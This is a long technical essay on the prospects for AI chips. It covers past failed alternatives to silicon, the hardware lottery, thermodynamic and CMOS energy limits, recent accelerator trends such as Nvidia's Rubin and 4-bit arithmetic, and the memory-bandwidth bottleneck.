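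X-ray lithography failed for similar reasons. Researchers proposed it in the early 1970s because X-rays have a much shorter wavelength than ordinary light, which many people expected to stop working at features of about one micrometre. IBM installed a small particle accelerator as an X-ray source in 1991. But optical lithography passed each of its supposed limits. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a blog post, says that the industry has considered and rejected X-rays twice, and takes this as a bad sign for a new company trying again. The post gives no source for the two rejections, and they are weaker evidence than they seem, because EUV lithography, which was first called "soft X-ray" lithography, also looked like a poor bet in the 1990s.

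A more recent case is 3D XPoint, a type of memory that Intel and Micron announced in 2015 as a product between flash storage and ordinary working memory (DRAM). It was much faster than flash, cheaper per bit than DRAM, and kept its data when the power was off. Programmers had to change their software to get the full benefit, and few did. Sales were too low for the companies to cut costs through mass production, while flash and DRAM kept getting cheaper. Micron withdrew in 2021, saying that its underused factory was costing it more than $400 million a year. Intel followed in 2022 and wrote off $559 million of inventory.

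### The moving target

Most of these developers, like the makers of the iWarp systolic machine, set out to beat the chips of the day but had to compete with chips released several years later. Suppose a rival design is ten times as good as mainstream chips when development begins, and takes seven years to reach the market. If mainstream chips double in performance every two years, they improve 11-fold in that time, and the new product is slightly worse than what customers can already buy. If they double every three years, they improve only 5-fold, and the rival is still twice as good at launch.

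| Mainstream chips double every | Rival's lead after 3 years | After 7 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.5x | 0.9x | 0.06x |
| 3 years | 5.0x | 2.0x | 0.3x |
| 4 years | 5.9x | 3.0x | 0.7x |

IBM's project came close to this example. In October 1982, *National Geographic* reported that a Josephson computer could carry out 60 million instructions a second, ten times as many as the fast computers of the time. An IBM executive, asked whether it would matter commercially, said he would know in the 1990s. By 1993, Intel was selling the Pentium, a mass-produced silicon chip that ran about 100 million instructions a second, though the comparison is rough because instructions differ between machines. The threefold lead that IBM expected in 1983 would have lasted just over three years against silicon that doubled in speed every two years.

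The table assumes that the rival's design stays the same throughout development. But designers can move a new architecture made of ordinary CMOS transistors to each new manufacturing process, which gives it some of the mainstream's gains. They usually can't do this with a new kind of device, which also tends to take longer to develop. Over 15 years, even slow mainstream progress wipes out a tenfold lead. Slower mainstream progress therefore helps new architectures more than new devices, unless the devices start with a lead much larger than tenfold.

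Past failures may make the chances of new hardware today look worse than they are. The blog post on the end of semiconductor progress argues that unconventional computers will probably not overtake ordinary chips, because many people have tried and none has succeeded despite the enormous reward. But nearly all of those attempts were made while mainstream chips were doubling about every two years. If transistor density now doubles only about every four years, as the earlier estimate from research spending suggested, a design that would have failed in 1985 might succeed today. But AI chips also improve in ways other than density, so new designs may still have to compete with chips that improve faster than this.

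Mainstream chips could also become harder to beat on price even if they stopped getting faster. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* estimates that manufacturing technology spreads to most countries about ten years after it is introduced. If progress stopped, competitors would catch up with the leading manufacturers, profit margins would fall and customers could use the same chips for decades. An alternative chip would then need to be cheaper than mainstream chips sold for little more than they cost to make.

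Slower progress in mainstream chips would not have solved every problem in these programmes. IBM would still have lacked a fast memory in 1983, and ICOT would still have lacked applications that people wanted. The Cray-3 and X-ray lithography would probably have benefited most, because their main problem was that silicon and optical lithography kept improving during their delays.

Alternatives do sometimes replace mainstream technology. IBM compared Josephson junctions with bipolar transistors, an older type of silicon transistor. About a decade later, CMOS replaced bipolar transistors in large computers because bipolar transistors used too much power. CMOS was slower at first, but manufacturers had been selling it for watches, calculators and small computers, and those sales paid for its improvement. None of the programmes in the first table had a comparable market.

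### The hardware lottery

Better hardware can also lose because developers have designed their software for other hardware. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks, for example, took off only once researchers ran them on GPUs.

The effect then reinforces itself. Researchers prefer models that run fast on the chips they have, chipmakers tune the next generation for those models, and programmers write software libraries for both. Hooker argues that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try other approaches. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this argument to current language models, suggesting that transformers may stay dominant because accelerators suit them, while developers neglect text diffusion, in which a model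 refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word.

A new chip has to compete with years of software tuning for GPUs. As an example with invented figures, suppose a new chip has three times the peak speed of a GPU at the same price. If developers can use 40 percent of the GPU's peak but only 15 percent of the new chip's, the new chip does about 1.1 times as much useful work. Most customers would not rewrite their software for that gain, so the share of the new chip's peak that developers can use would grow slowly.

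Designing a chip around one method is also risky because the method may go out of fashion. ICOT built its processors for logic, but AI moved to neural networks. DARPA told its first group of parallel-computer designers to leave out hardware for arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, partly to save money and avoid annoying supercomputer makers. It also believed that AI would not need such arithmetic, which makes up almost all of the computation in neural networks. The company Taalas goes further and builds a particular model into the chip itself. This seems to make the chip extremely fast, but it loses most of its value once customers want a different model.

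Researchers can also write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends. This would give manufacturers a reason to make the chips. It is easier for a university group than building a chip, but a scientist whose career depends on results this year may not want to wait for the hardware.

Large AI companies have a stronger reason to switch, because a few models now account for a great deal of computing. A company that spends $10 billion a year on chips might need 200 engineers, at $500,000 each, to spend a year rewriting its software for a new one. That work would cost $100 million, which the company would recover within a year if the new chip saved 1 percent. A laboratory that bought one $5 million computer in 1988 could not have justified that expense.

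Orders from 2025 and 2026 suggest this reasoning is right, at least for the largest buyers. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, and Amazon said it was running nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips in a system for Anthropic. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized processors. Smaller chipmakers have found it harder to attract buyers. Graphcore, a British start-up whose unusual processor spread its memory across the chip, struggled to win customers from Nvidia and sold itself to SoftBank in 2024, reportedly for less than investors had put in.

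All of these chips use ordinary digital CMOS, and the large buyers use them for the same kinds of models that run on GPUs. The buyers' engineers had to rewrite software but didn't have to invent new models. A chip that computes with light or random noise may give slightly different answers each time, so its buyers might have to retrain their models or develop new ones. That would cost far more than the $100 million in the example, and these orders don't show whether anyone would pay it.

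## How far physics lets chips improve

A new kind of hardware has to beat CMOS chips that are still improving, so its chances depend on how much better CMOS can get. The 200-fold limit in the earlier examples is a central estimate, and CMOS chips could plausibly become 50 to 1,000 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100. The Landauer limit, which applies to any chip that erases information, is thousands of times further away, but nobody knows how to build a practical chip that comes close to it.

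### The Landauer limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit must release heat. The reason is easiest to see in an imaginary memory that consists of one gas molecule in a box. The molecule is in the left half of the box for 0 and in the right half for 1. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. To do this, someone can slide a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, and its average pressure is kT/V, where V is the volume, T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the piston halves the volume gives:

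work = kT ln 2

The molecule's temperature is unchanged, so its energy is too, and all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, each erasure releases 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is therefore enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

The same limit holds for any other kind of memory. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat. *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, a 2014 review by Markov, reports that experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

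Cooling the chip doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. At 4 kelvin, an erasure needs only 1/75 as much energy as at room temperature (300 kelvin), but even an ideal refrigerator uses 74 joules to move each joule of heat from the chip to the room, so the total is the same. Reversible computing could use less energy because it avoids erasing bits.

### Why real circuits need more energy

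Switching a logic gate in a modern chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, according to figures that Ho and colleagues collected. Even the lower figure is about 35,000 times the Landauer limit.

Part of the gap comes from the energy needed for reliability. A circuit keeps a 0 from turning into a 1 with an energy barrier between them, but random thermal motion occasionally carries the circuit over it. The chance of this is roughly e^(−E/kT) for a barrier of height E. With a barrier of only kT ln 2, the chance is one half, so the circuit could not store any information.

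An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. To keep errors below one a year, the energy barrier has to be about 61 kT, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is about 90 times the Landauer limit. Neural networks can tolerate some errors, but even a chip that got one switch in a million wrong would still need a barrier of about 14 kT.

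In principle, a circuit could recover most of the barrier energy by charging and discharging slowly. Ordinary CMOS circuits discharge fast and lose nearly all of it.

Voltage is the other main reason, since energy use rises with the square of the voltage and chips still use about 0.7 volts. Lowering it is hard because a transistor's current falls by at most a factor of ten for each 60 millivolts taken off its gate, a limit set by the spread in the electrons' thermal energies. In theory a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts, but its "on" current would then be only four times its "off" current. Ho and colleagues expect that correcting the resulting errors would cancel the energy savings.

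The most efficient voltage is probably higher, around 0.2 volts. Below that, circuits become so slow that the current leaking through them during each operation wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. Going from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut switching energy about 12-fold, and Markov reports that some slow, low-voltage circuits may use a hundred times less energy than ordinary ones. But a company that runs its chips slowly has to buy more of them. Running them slowly makes little sense while an H100 costs ten times as much as its electricity, but it would make more sense if chips became cheap.

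### Estimating the limit for CMOS

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient a CMOS chip could get by adding up the energy that its transistors and wires need for one operation on 4-bit numbers. They chose 4 bits because shorter numbers take less energy and developers can train some neural networks with them. Their formula is:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term covers transistors, where Q is the energy lost per switch and N is the number of switches per operation. The second term covers wires, assuming each switch also charges one wire. C is the wire's capacitance per metre (the charge each metre holds per volt), L is its length and V is the voltage.

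| Quantity | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Main reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | Earlier estimates of what a reliable switch needs |
| Switches per operation (N) | 30 | 3,000 | Size of a 4-bit multiplier, with or without control circuits |
| Capacitance of wires (C) | 0.2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm | Today's value, and a tenth of it |
| Length of each wire (L) | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
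| Voltage (V) | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | Lowest practical value, and an industry forecast |

The number of switches comes from an existing design for a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 370 transistors. Ho and colleagues round this down to 300 and assume that a tenth of them switch in a typical operation. Real chips have a lot of other circuitry. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per cycle. Even if only a third of them are used for these operations, that is ten times as many as the 16-bit multiplier alone should need.

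The wires may be harder to improve than the transistors. Their capacitance stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022. Better insulation could reduce it by a factor of four at most, and the best insulators are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows signals down. Ho and colleagues' estimate of a tenfold improvement is deliberately optimistic.

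The formula leaves out leakage because a check showed that it was small. In a chip the size of the H100, leakage would use about a hundredth of a watt with FinFETs, compared with about 520 watts of the H100's 700-watt budget with the flat transistors that chips used before. Leakage could matter again at very low voltages, so the optimistic end of the voltage range may not be achievable.

As a rough check, the middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale) gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for the transistors and slightly more for the wires, which together allow 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from every range many times and got an average of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their figure is lower because the energy for either the transistors or the wires is often well above its middle value, and the larger of the two makes up most of the total.

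They converted this limit from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers to compare it with the H100. Multiplying two numbers by the schoolbook method takes a number of steps proportional to the square of their length, so a 16-bit operation should use 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². Ho and colleagues' summary of the work gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times, which is about one standard deviation on either side of this estimate.

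The published range for wires, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, seems to contain an error, because it matches the formula only if the voltage is not squared. If the random draws contain the same mistake, the central estimate is too low, perhaps by a factor of two. On the other hand, the most optimistic values imply charging a wire with less than kT ln 2 of energy, a signal so weak that thermal noise would drown it out. Neither problem matters much for an estimate meant to be accurate only to an order of magnitude.

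AI training could grow for a long time before reaching a limit this high. Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at the limit, using as much energy as the world consumed in 2021, could perform about 10³⁵ FLOP in a year. A thousandth of that energy would still allow a training run several hundred times as large as the one Epoch considered feasible for 2030.

### How much of this room newer chips have used

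Newer chips have used little of the room for efficiency gains in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia lists its latest accelerator, Rubin, at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, four times the speed of the H100. AgentWiki, an unofficial source, puts Rubin's power draw at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, which would make it only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100.

Whole systems have improved more. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubin chips, which works out at 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 11.3 kilowatts (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*), so it performs about 0.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, excluding cooling. The Rubin site is therefore about 2.3 times as efficient, if all its chips can run at full speed on 100 megawatts.

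CMOS chips could therefore still become 90 to 170 times more energy-efficient at 16 bits, depending on the comparison. Progress has been slower than the earlier trend reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which would have meant nearly a fourfold gain in the four years between the two chips. Epoch AI also lists a Meta chip that was already about as efficient as Rubin at 16 bits.

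This is partly Nvidia's choice. According to SemiAnalysis, Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor at 4 and 8 bits, but only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits. Developers who can use 4-bit numbers get about 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule from a Rubin site, almost nine times the 16-bit figure.

Rubin looks further from the limit at 4 bits than at 16, with room for about a 340-fold improvement in energy efficiency. Ho and colleagues assume that going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the energy per operation 16-fold, but Rubin achieves only a ninefold cut. Designers may still find ways to get the rest. But the assumption may be too generous, because the energy needed to move the data falls only about fourfold, however little the multiplication uses.

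If efficiency went back to growing by 40 percent a year, counting from the H100's release in 2022, CMOS chips would reach the central estimate of the limit around 2038. At the ends of the range, 50 and 1,000, the dates would be about 2034 and 2043. These dates are probably too early, since progress would slow near the limit.

### From CMOS to the Landauer limit

Forethought estimates that chips approaching the Landauer limit could be about six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than present chips. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At the limit, one joule is enough to erase 3 × 10²⁰ bits, so a chip could perform 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought puts present chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves about 6.5 orders of magnitude for improvement.

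These figures mix number formats. The limit is for 8-bit numbers, while the two orders of magnitude that Forethought allows for current kinds of chip come from Ho and colleagues' 16-bit comparison. The 10¹³ figure has no stated format, and is about seven times what the H100 achieves at 16 bits. But using 8 bits throughout hardly changes the result. A Rubin site performs about 7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at 8 bits, which is 6.6 orders of magnitude below the limit.

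The assumption of ten erasures matters much more. Forethought's rough note leaves out most of the sources of energy use in real circuits. The table adds these sources back one at a time, for 8-bit numbers. The second and third rows are rough calculations from the figures above.

| Assumption | FLOP per joule | Room above a Rubin site |
|---|---|---|
| Ten erasures at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 4,000,000x |
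| Ten switches with enough energy to be reliable | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 57,000x |
| 120 reliable switches, as in a minimal multiplier | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 5,000x |
| Ho and colleagues' central estimate, with wires and overheads | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 170x |

Most of Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude therefore depend on changing how chips work, not just on manufacturing them better. Designers would have to recover the energy used in each switch, multiply numbers with far fewer switches, or nearly eliminate the energy used by wires. No law of physics rules out these changes, but the estimate doesn't show that any of them is practical.

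### Forecasts of when progress will level off

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when GPUs will stop getting faster, and how fast they will be by then, based on how small transistors can get. Its simple model, fitted to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, predicts speed from the size of the transistors and the number of cores (the chip's separate computing units). The model assumes that transistors shrink at the historical rate until they reach a minimum of about 0.7 to 3 nanometres. After that, designers can only divide the same transistors among more cores, until each core has as few as it can work with. The model predicts that transistors will reach their limit around 2030 and cores around 2033, after which speed on 32-bit numbers stays between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

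Chips reached the bottom of that range early. Epoch AI's later list of AI hardware includes a Chinese chip from 2022 with 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an AMD chip from 2023 with 1.6 × 10¹⁴. Rubin has 1.3 × 10¹⁴, so 32-bit speed has hardly moved since. AI developers now do most of their arithmetic with shorter numbers, so this doesn't show that chips have hit a limit. The model leaves out the matrix units that handle shorter numbers, which make Rubin 30 times as fast at 16 bits and 270 times as fast at 4 bits as it is at 32 bits.

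The model's transistor sizes are also doubtful, because they are taken from the names of manufacturing processes, which no longer describe any real dimension. In the process called 3 nanometres, neighbouring gates are 48 nanometres apart. Epoch found that the names had closely tracked the size of the transistor's smallest part, but a process with a name near the limit could still leave a lot of room between transistors.

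Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which forecast AI progress from comparisons with brains and evolution, assumed that computation per dollar would level off about six orders of magnitude above its 2020 level. This is hard to reconcile with the CMOS energy limit. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would buy about 10²² FLOP at Ho and colleagues' 16-bit limit, about 2,000 times what a dollar spent on an H100 and its power bought in 2023. Switching to 4-bit numbers would add a factor of 16, and progress between 2020 and 2023 contributed roughly another factor of two. Together, these gains come to just under five orders of magnitude, even if the chips were free. The rest would have to come from cheaper electricity, a CMOS limit near the top of its range, or another kind of hardware.

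Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected much less progress, with computation per dollar improving only 10- to 100-fold in about 15 years. This was part of their argument that AI able to do nearly all human work cheaply was very unlikely by 2043. They started from the improvement between Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which raised price-performance by about 27 percent a year. They expected transistor density and clock speed to grow more slowly after that, with most of the gains coming from better chip design.

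So far, price-performance has grown faster than they expected. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the average dollar spent on AI chips had bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. That is a 3.3-fold gain over three years, compared with twofold at 27 percent a year. At that rate, price-performance would pass the top of their range before 2035. But three years is a short period, and most of the gain came from one generation of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's estimate also holds the price of some chips constant, so it misses later discounts.

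Transistor density is harder to judge. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, mostly on two large pieces of silicon. If each is the size of an H100, density has roughly doubled in four years, or grown by 20 percent a year, slightly faster than between the A100 and the H100. However, the H100 used only about 57 percent of the density that its manufacturing process allowed, while Rubin seems to use nearly all of what its own process allows, so Nvidia can't repeat that gain.

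The processes themselves have improved more slowly, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a blog post that reviews forecasts from 2021, reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre process raised the density of the densest chips by only about 35 percent. The main version of that process did not shrink on-chip memory cells.

The post also grades a prediction, made with 65 percent confidence, that chips would perform about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028. It puts the gain so far at 2.9-fold, which would reach about eightfold by 2028 if the trend continued. A language model produced this estimate, so it needs checking. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figures show a 1.8-fold gain from the A100 to the H100, and the step to Rubin adds a further 1.2- to 1.6-fold. The combined gain is 2.2- to 2.9-fold, which suggests that chips will fall short of the prediction at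 16 bits.

### Why declared limits often move

People who doubt these limits can point to many earlier ones that engineers passed. In one of Markov's examples, the usual optical formula implies that lithography machines using 193-nanometre light should not be able to print details smaller than about 69 nanometres. Chipmakers still used these machines for the 14-nanometre generation by distorting the mask so that the blurred image came out right.

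Industry roadmaps, which record what chipmakers jointly expect, have been wrong in both directions. In the early 2000s the roadmap predicted that leakage would soon use more power than computing, but by 2014 leakage took less than 2 percent of a processor's energy. The roadmap also predicted processors running at 10 gigahertz, but they stayed at 3 to 4. More recently, the roadmap postponed a pattern of lines 8 nanometres wide from 2028 to 2033. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* notes that this could mean progress has stalled. It could also mean that chipmakers found easier improvements, such as moving the power supply to the back of the chip, and don't need such fine lines as soon.

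The Landauer limit on energy use follows from the second law of thermodynamics, so no manufacturing method can change it. The 60-millivolt rule is nearly as firm for ordinary transistors, though a switch that worked on a different principle could avoid it. Roadmaps are less firm than either, because they predict what engineers will achieve by a certain date with known methods, and a new method can prove them wrong.

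Ho and colleagues' limit is somewhere in between. The formula is sound physics, but its values for the lowest voltage, the shortest wires and the fewest switches are engineering judgements, and engineers have often beaten such judgements. The limit also covers only the kind of CMOS they modelled, so a chip that recovered most of the energy of each switch could exceed it without proving it wrong.

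Some physical limits are too distant to be useful. Markov cites two calculations from basic physics that would let Moore's law continue, one for another 150 years and the other for another 600. He considers limits on communication more relevant, because signals take time to travel and only so many processors fit near one another. By this argument, a calculation that takes a trillion steps on one processor would take at least roughly 10,000 steps on a flat chip, however many processors the chip had. Stacking processors in three dimensions lowers this minimum to about 1,000, but only with an unlimited number of layers. Chips with two or three layers gain much less, and more efficient transistors would not help, because the delay comes from distance.

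## What improved AI chips so far and how much of it is left

AI chips are still improving fast. The average performance per dollar spent on them rose about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. But most of the past decade's speed gains came from changes engineers can make only once, such as switching to numbers with fewer bits. Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic for most of that time, so much of a chip's advertised speed goes unused.

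### How fast accelerators are improving

| Measure | Growth per year | Chips and period |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits | 36% | Many makers, long-run trend to 2024 |
| Speed at 16 bits | 62% | Nvidia data-centre GPUs |
| Price-performance | 30% | Leading data-centre chips, to 2024 |
| Price-performance | 49% (range 36–66%) | Average dollar spent, 2023–2025 |
| Energy efficiency | 34–40% | Leading supercomputers and chips, to about 2025 |
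| Memory bandwidth | 18% | 47 accelerators, 2010–2023 |
| Memory bandwidth | 62% | Nvidia's H100 (2022) to AMD's MI455X (2026) |

The 36 percent trend in speed comes from Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports that Del Sozzo and colleagues found much faster improvement in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which doubled in speed every 1.43 years. Rahman's figure leaves out the extra speed from matrix units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. That omission probably explains much of the difference.

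The estimates of price-performance also measure different things. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) looked at leading chips and used the price of a whole server. Epoch AI's newer estimate covers 24 chips and gives more weight to the ones customers spent more on. It multiplies each chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, so doubling the speed by halving the length doesn't count as an improvement.

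By this measure, price-performance rose 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as customers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. But Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at what customers pay, so much of the difference is probably Nvidia's profit. Stronger competition could raise performance per dollar for a while even if the chips themselves didn't improve.

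Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory, used to grow more slowly than computing speed. It doubled about every four years, compared with 2.3 years for speed, according to a 2023 Epoch study summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*. Bandwidth has grown much faster in the newest AI chips. Nvidia's H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second and its B200 reads 8, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. AMD's MI455X has a peak of 23.3, according to PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs*. That is about seven times the H100's bandwidth, after four years.

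Faster chips contributed about a quarter of the growth in training compute for leading models since 2018, measured on a logarithmic scale. This share is based on Heffernan's report that the number of chips has grown 1.7-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold.

### Where the gains came from

In 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down a thousandfold increase in how fast a single Nvidia chip could run neural networks between 2012 and 2022. The table's last column is a rough estimate for the four years since. It compares the H100's speed at 8 bits with Rubin's at 4 bits, which is about 17 times as high.

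| Source of the gain | 2012–2022 (Dally) | H100 to Rubin, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, and more of the chip given to them | 16x | 4x |
| Matrix units and other complex instructions | 12.5x | About 1x |
| Process technology | 2.5x | 2x |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2x | Not counted |
| Packaging (more silicon in each chip) | Not counted | 2x |
| Total | 1,000x | About 17x |

Using shorter numbers has improved AI chips the most so far. A multiplier for 8-bit numbers is about 16 times smaller than one for 32-bit numbers. Moving to 4 bits is harder because a 4-bit number can take at most 16 values, so Nvidia's 4-bit format adds a shared 8-bit scaling factor for every block of 16 numbers. This lets blocks of tiny weights and blocks of large ones both use the full range of values, at an average of 4.5 bits per number.

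The results so far are good. According to Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, converting DeepSeek-R1 from 8 bits to this format changed its scores on reasoning and knowledge tests by only a point or two. Training the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 was 1.9 times as fast with this format as at 8 bits. A network trained with a rival 4-bit format needed 36 percent more text to reach the same loss, so the exact format matters. These are Nvidia's own figures, but other developers have begun to use 4-bit numbers too. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek released its V4 model with a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit weights.

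There is little room left to shorten the numbers that store a model's weights. An ordinary number needs at least one bit, so weights could shrink at most another fourfold, from four bits to one, and the loss of accuracy would probably stop developers well before that.

Matrix units save energy by doing many multiplications per instruction. Before a chip can multiply anything, it has to fetch, decode and schedule an instruction. This control work takes 20 to 40 picojoules, while multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 1.1, according to *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, a set of slides by the Stanford computer architect John Hennessy (2026). If each instruction multiplies one pair of numbers, control uses about 95 percent of the energy. An instruction that multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices covers 64 multiplications, which cuts control's share to about 30 percent, and larger matrices reduce it further.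 Control circuits took up only 2 percent of Google's second TPU, so designers have almost nothing left to gain this way.

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's version doubles peak speed, but only if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Developers have to remove weights to fit this pattern and usually retrain the network to recover the lost accuracy. Few do, so the advertised doubling is rarely achieved in practice.

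Packaging lets Rubin combine two large pieces of silicon where the H100 has one. This makes the chip faster, but the extra silicon costs money and uses power, so packaging improves FLOP per dollar and per joule much less than it improves speed. Process technology is the only source of improvement in the table that manufacturers renew with every generation, and it raised density by at most about 20 percent a year between the H100 and Rubin.

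In his slides, Hennessy describes the easy gains from specialised chips as "largely harvested". He thinks further progress will need new algorithms, models, architectures and manufacturing technology, designed together.

### The memory bottleneck

The energy it takes to fetch a number rises with distance. Hennessy's slides give these figures:

| Operation | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| Multiply two 16-bit numbers | 1.1 |
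| Read from a register, beside the arithmetic unit | 6 |
| Read from the nearest cache | 10 |
| Read from the middle cache | 20 |
| Read from the largest, most distant cache | 100 |
| Read from a separate memory chip | 1,300–2,600 |

The caches are small memories on the processor, and all three levels use the same technology. As Dettmers points out in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the larger caches are slower because signals have to travel further.

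A read from a separate memory chip typically brings in 64 bits, or four 16-bit numbers, so fetching each number takes 325 to 650 picojoules, about 300 to 600 times as much energy as multiplying it. These figures are for older chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory chips stacked right beside the processor, uses about a quarter as much energy per read, according to Hennessy. But arithmetic now takes less energy too, so fetching a number still takes hundreds of times as much energy as multiplying it.

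Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Between Google's TPU v2 of 2017 and its TPU v7, peak arithmetic speed rose 50-fold and memory bandwidth 12-fold. To reach the chip's full speed, a program had to perform 77 operations for every byte it fetched from memory on the v2, and it has to perform 312 on the v7.

When a model writes a reply, the chip runs far below its peak arithmetic speed. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read all the weights in use for each token. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read that much 48 times a second, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second. At that rate, the chip uses about 0.3 percent of its peak arithmetic speed.

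Serving 100 users at once helps a great deal, because they can share each fetched weight. But the model also stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache, which users can share only if their conversations begin with the same text. In a model built like Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token at 16 bits. A conversation of 262,000 tokens would need 86 gigabytes, more than an H100's entire memory.

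Conversations this long are common when a model works as an agent, reading files and using tools over many steps. SemiAnalysis notes that operators then have to move cached data between machines and into slower storage, so the network and software matter as much as the chip.

Nvidia's H200 shows that better memory alone can make a chip faster. It has the same processor as the H100 but reads from memory 1.4 times as fast and can store 1.8 times as much. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's blog, the H200 runs a 70-billion-weight Llama model up to 1.9 times as fast. This gain is larger than the increase in memory speed, probably because the extra capacity lets the chip hold the caches of more users.

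Epoch now has a separate index for inference, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. It covers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. The test case is an agent with 262,000 tokens already in its cache and about 1,000 new ones to process, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch's results. By this index, a GB300 does eight times as much work as an H200, although its peak speed at 8 bits is only about 2.5 times as high. This gap is the main reason the world's capacity to run agents has grown faster than its raw computing capacity.

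However, the index is a calculation, and real systems are slower. When Epoch tested the model Kimi K3 on a GB300, throughput was about half what the index predicted.

### Have GPUs stopped improving?

Dettmers, who developed widely used methods for running and adapting models at 4 bits, argues that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully. Shrinking transistors makes arithmetic cheaper but memory relatively more expensive. He says it would be easy to build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but no memory could keep it supplied with data.

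In his account, GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and manufacturers then added features that each gave a one-time gain. He lists 16-bit numbers, matrix units, HBM, hardware that copies blocks of data between memories, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers.

Dettmers bases his claim about 4-bit numbers on his own experiments. In a fixed amount of memory, halving the bits per weight makes room for twice as many weights, which usually improves the model until the weights reach about 4 bits. Below that, the harm from rounding errors outweighs the benefit of the extra weights. Any further change would therefore save memory but reduce speed, or increase speed but use more memory.

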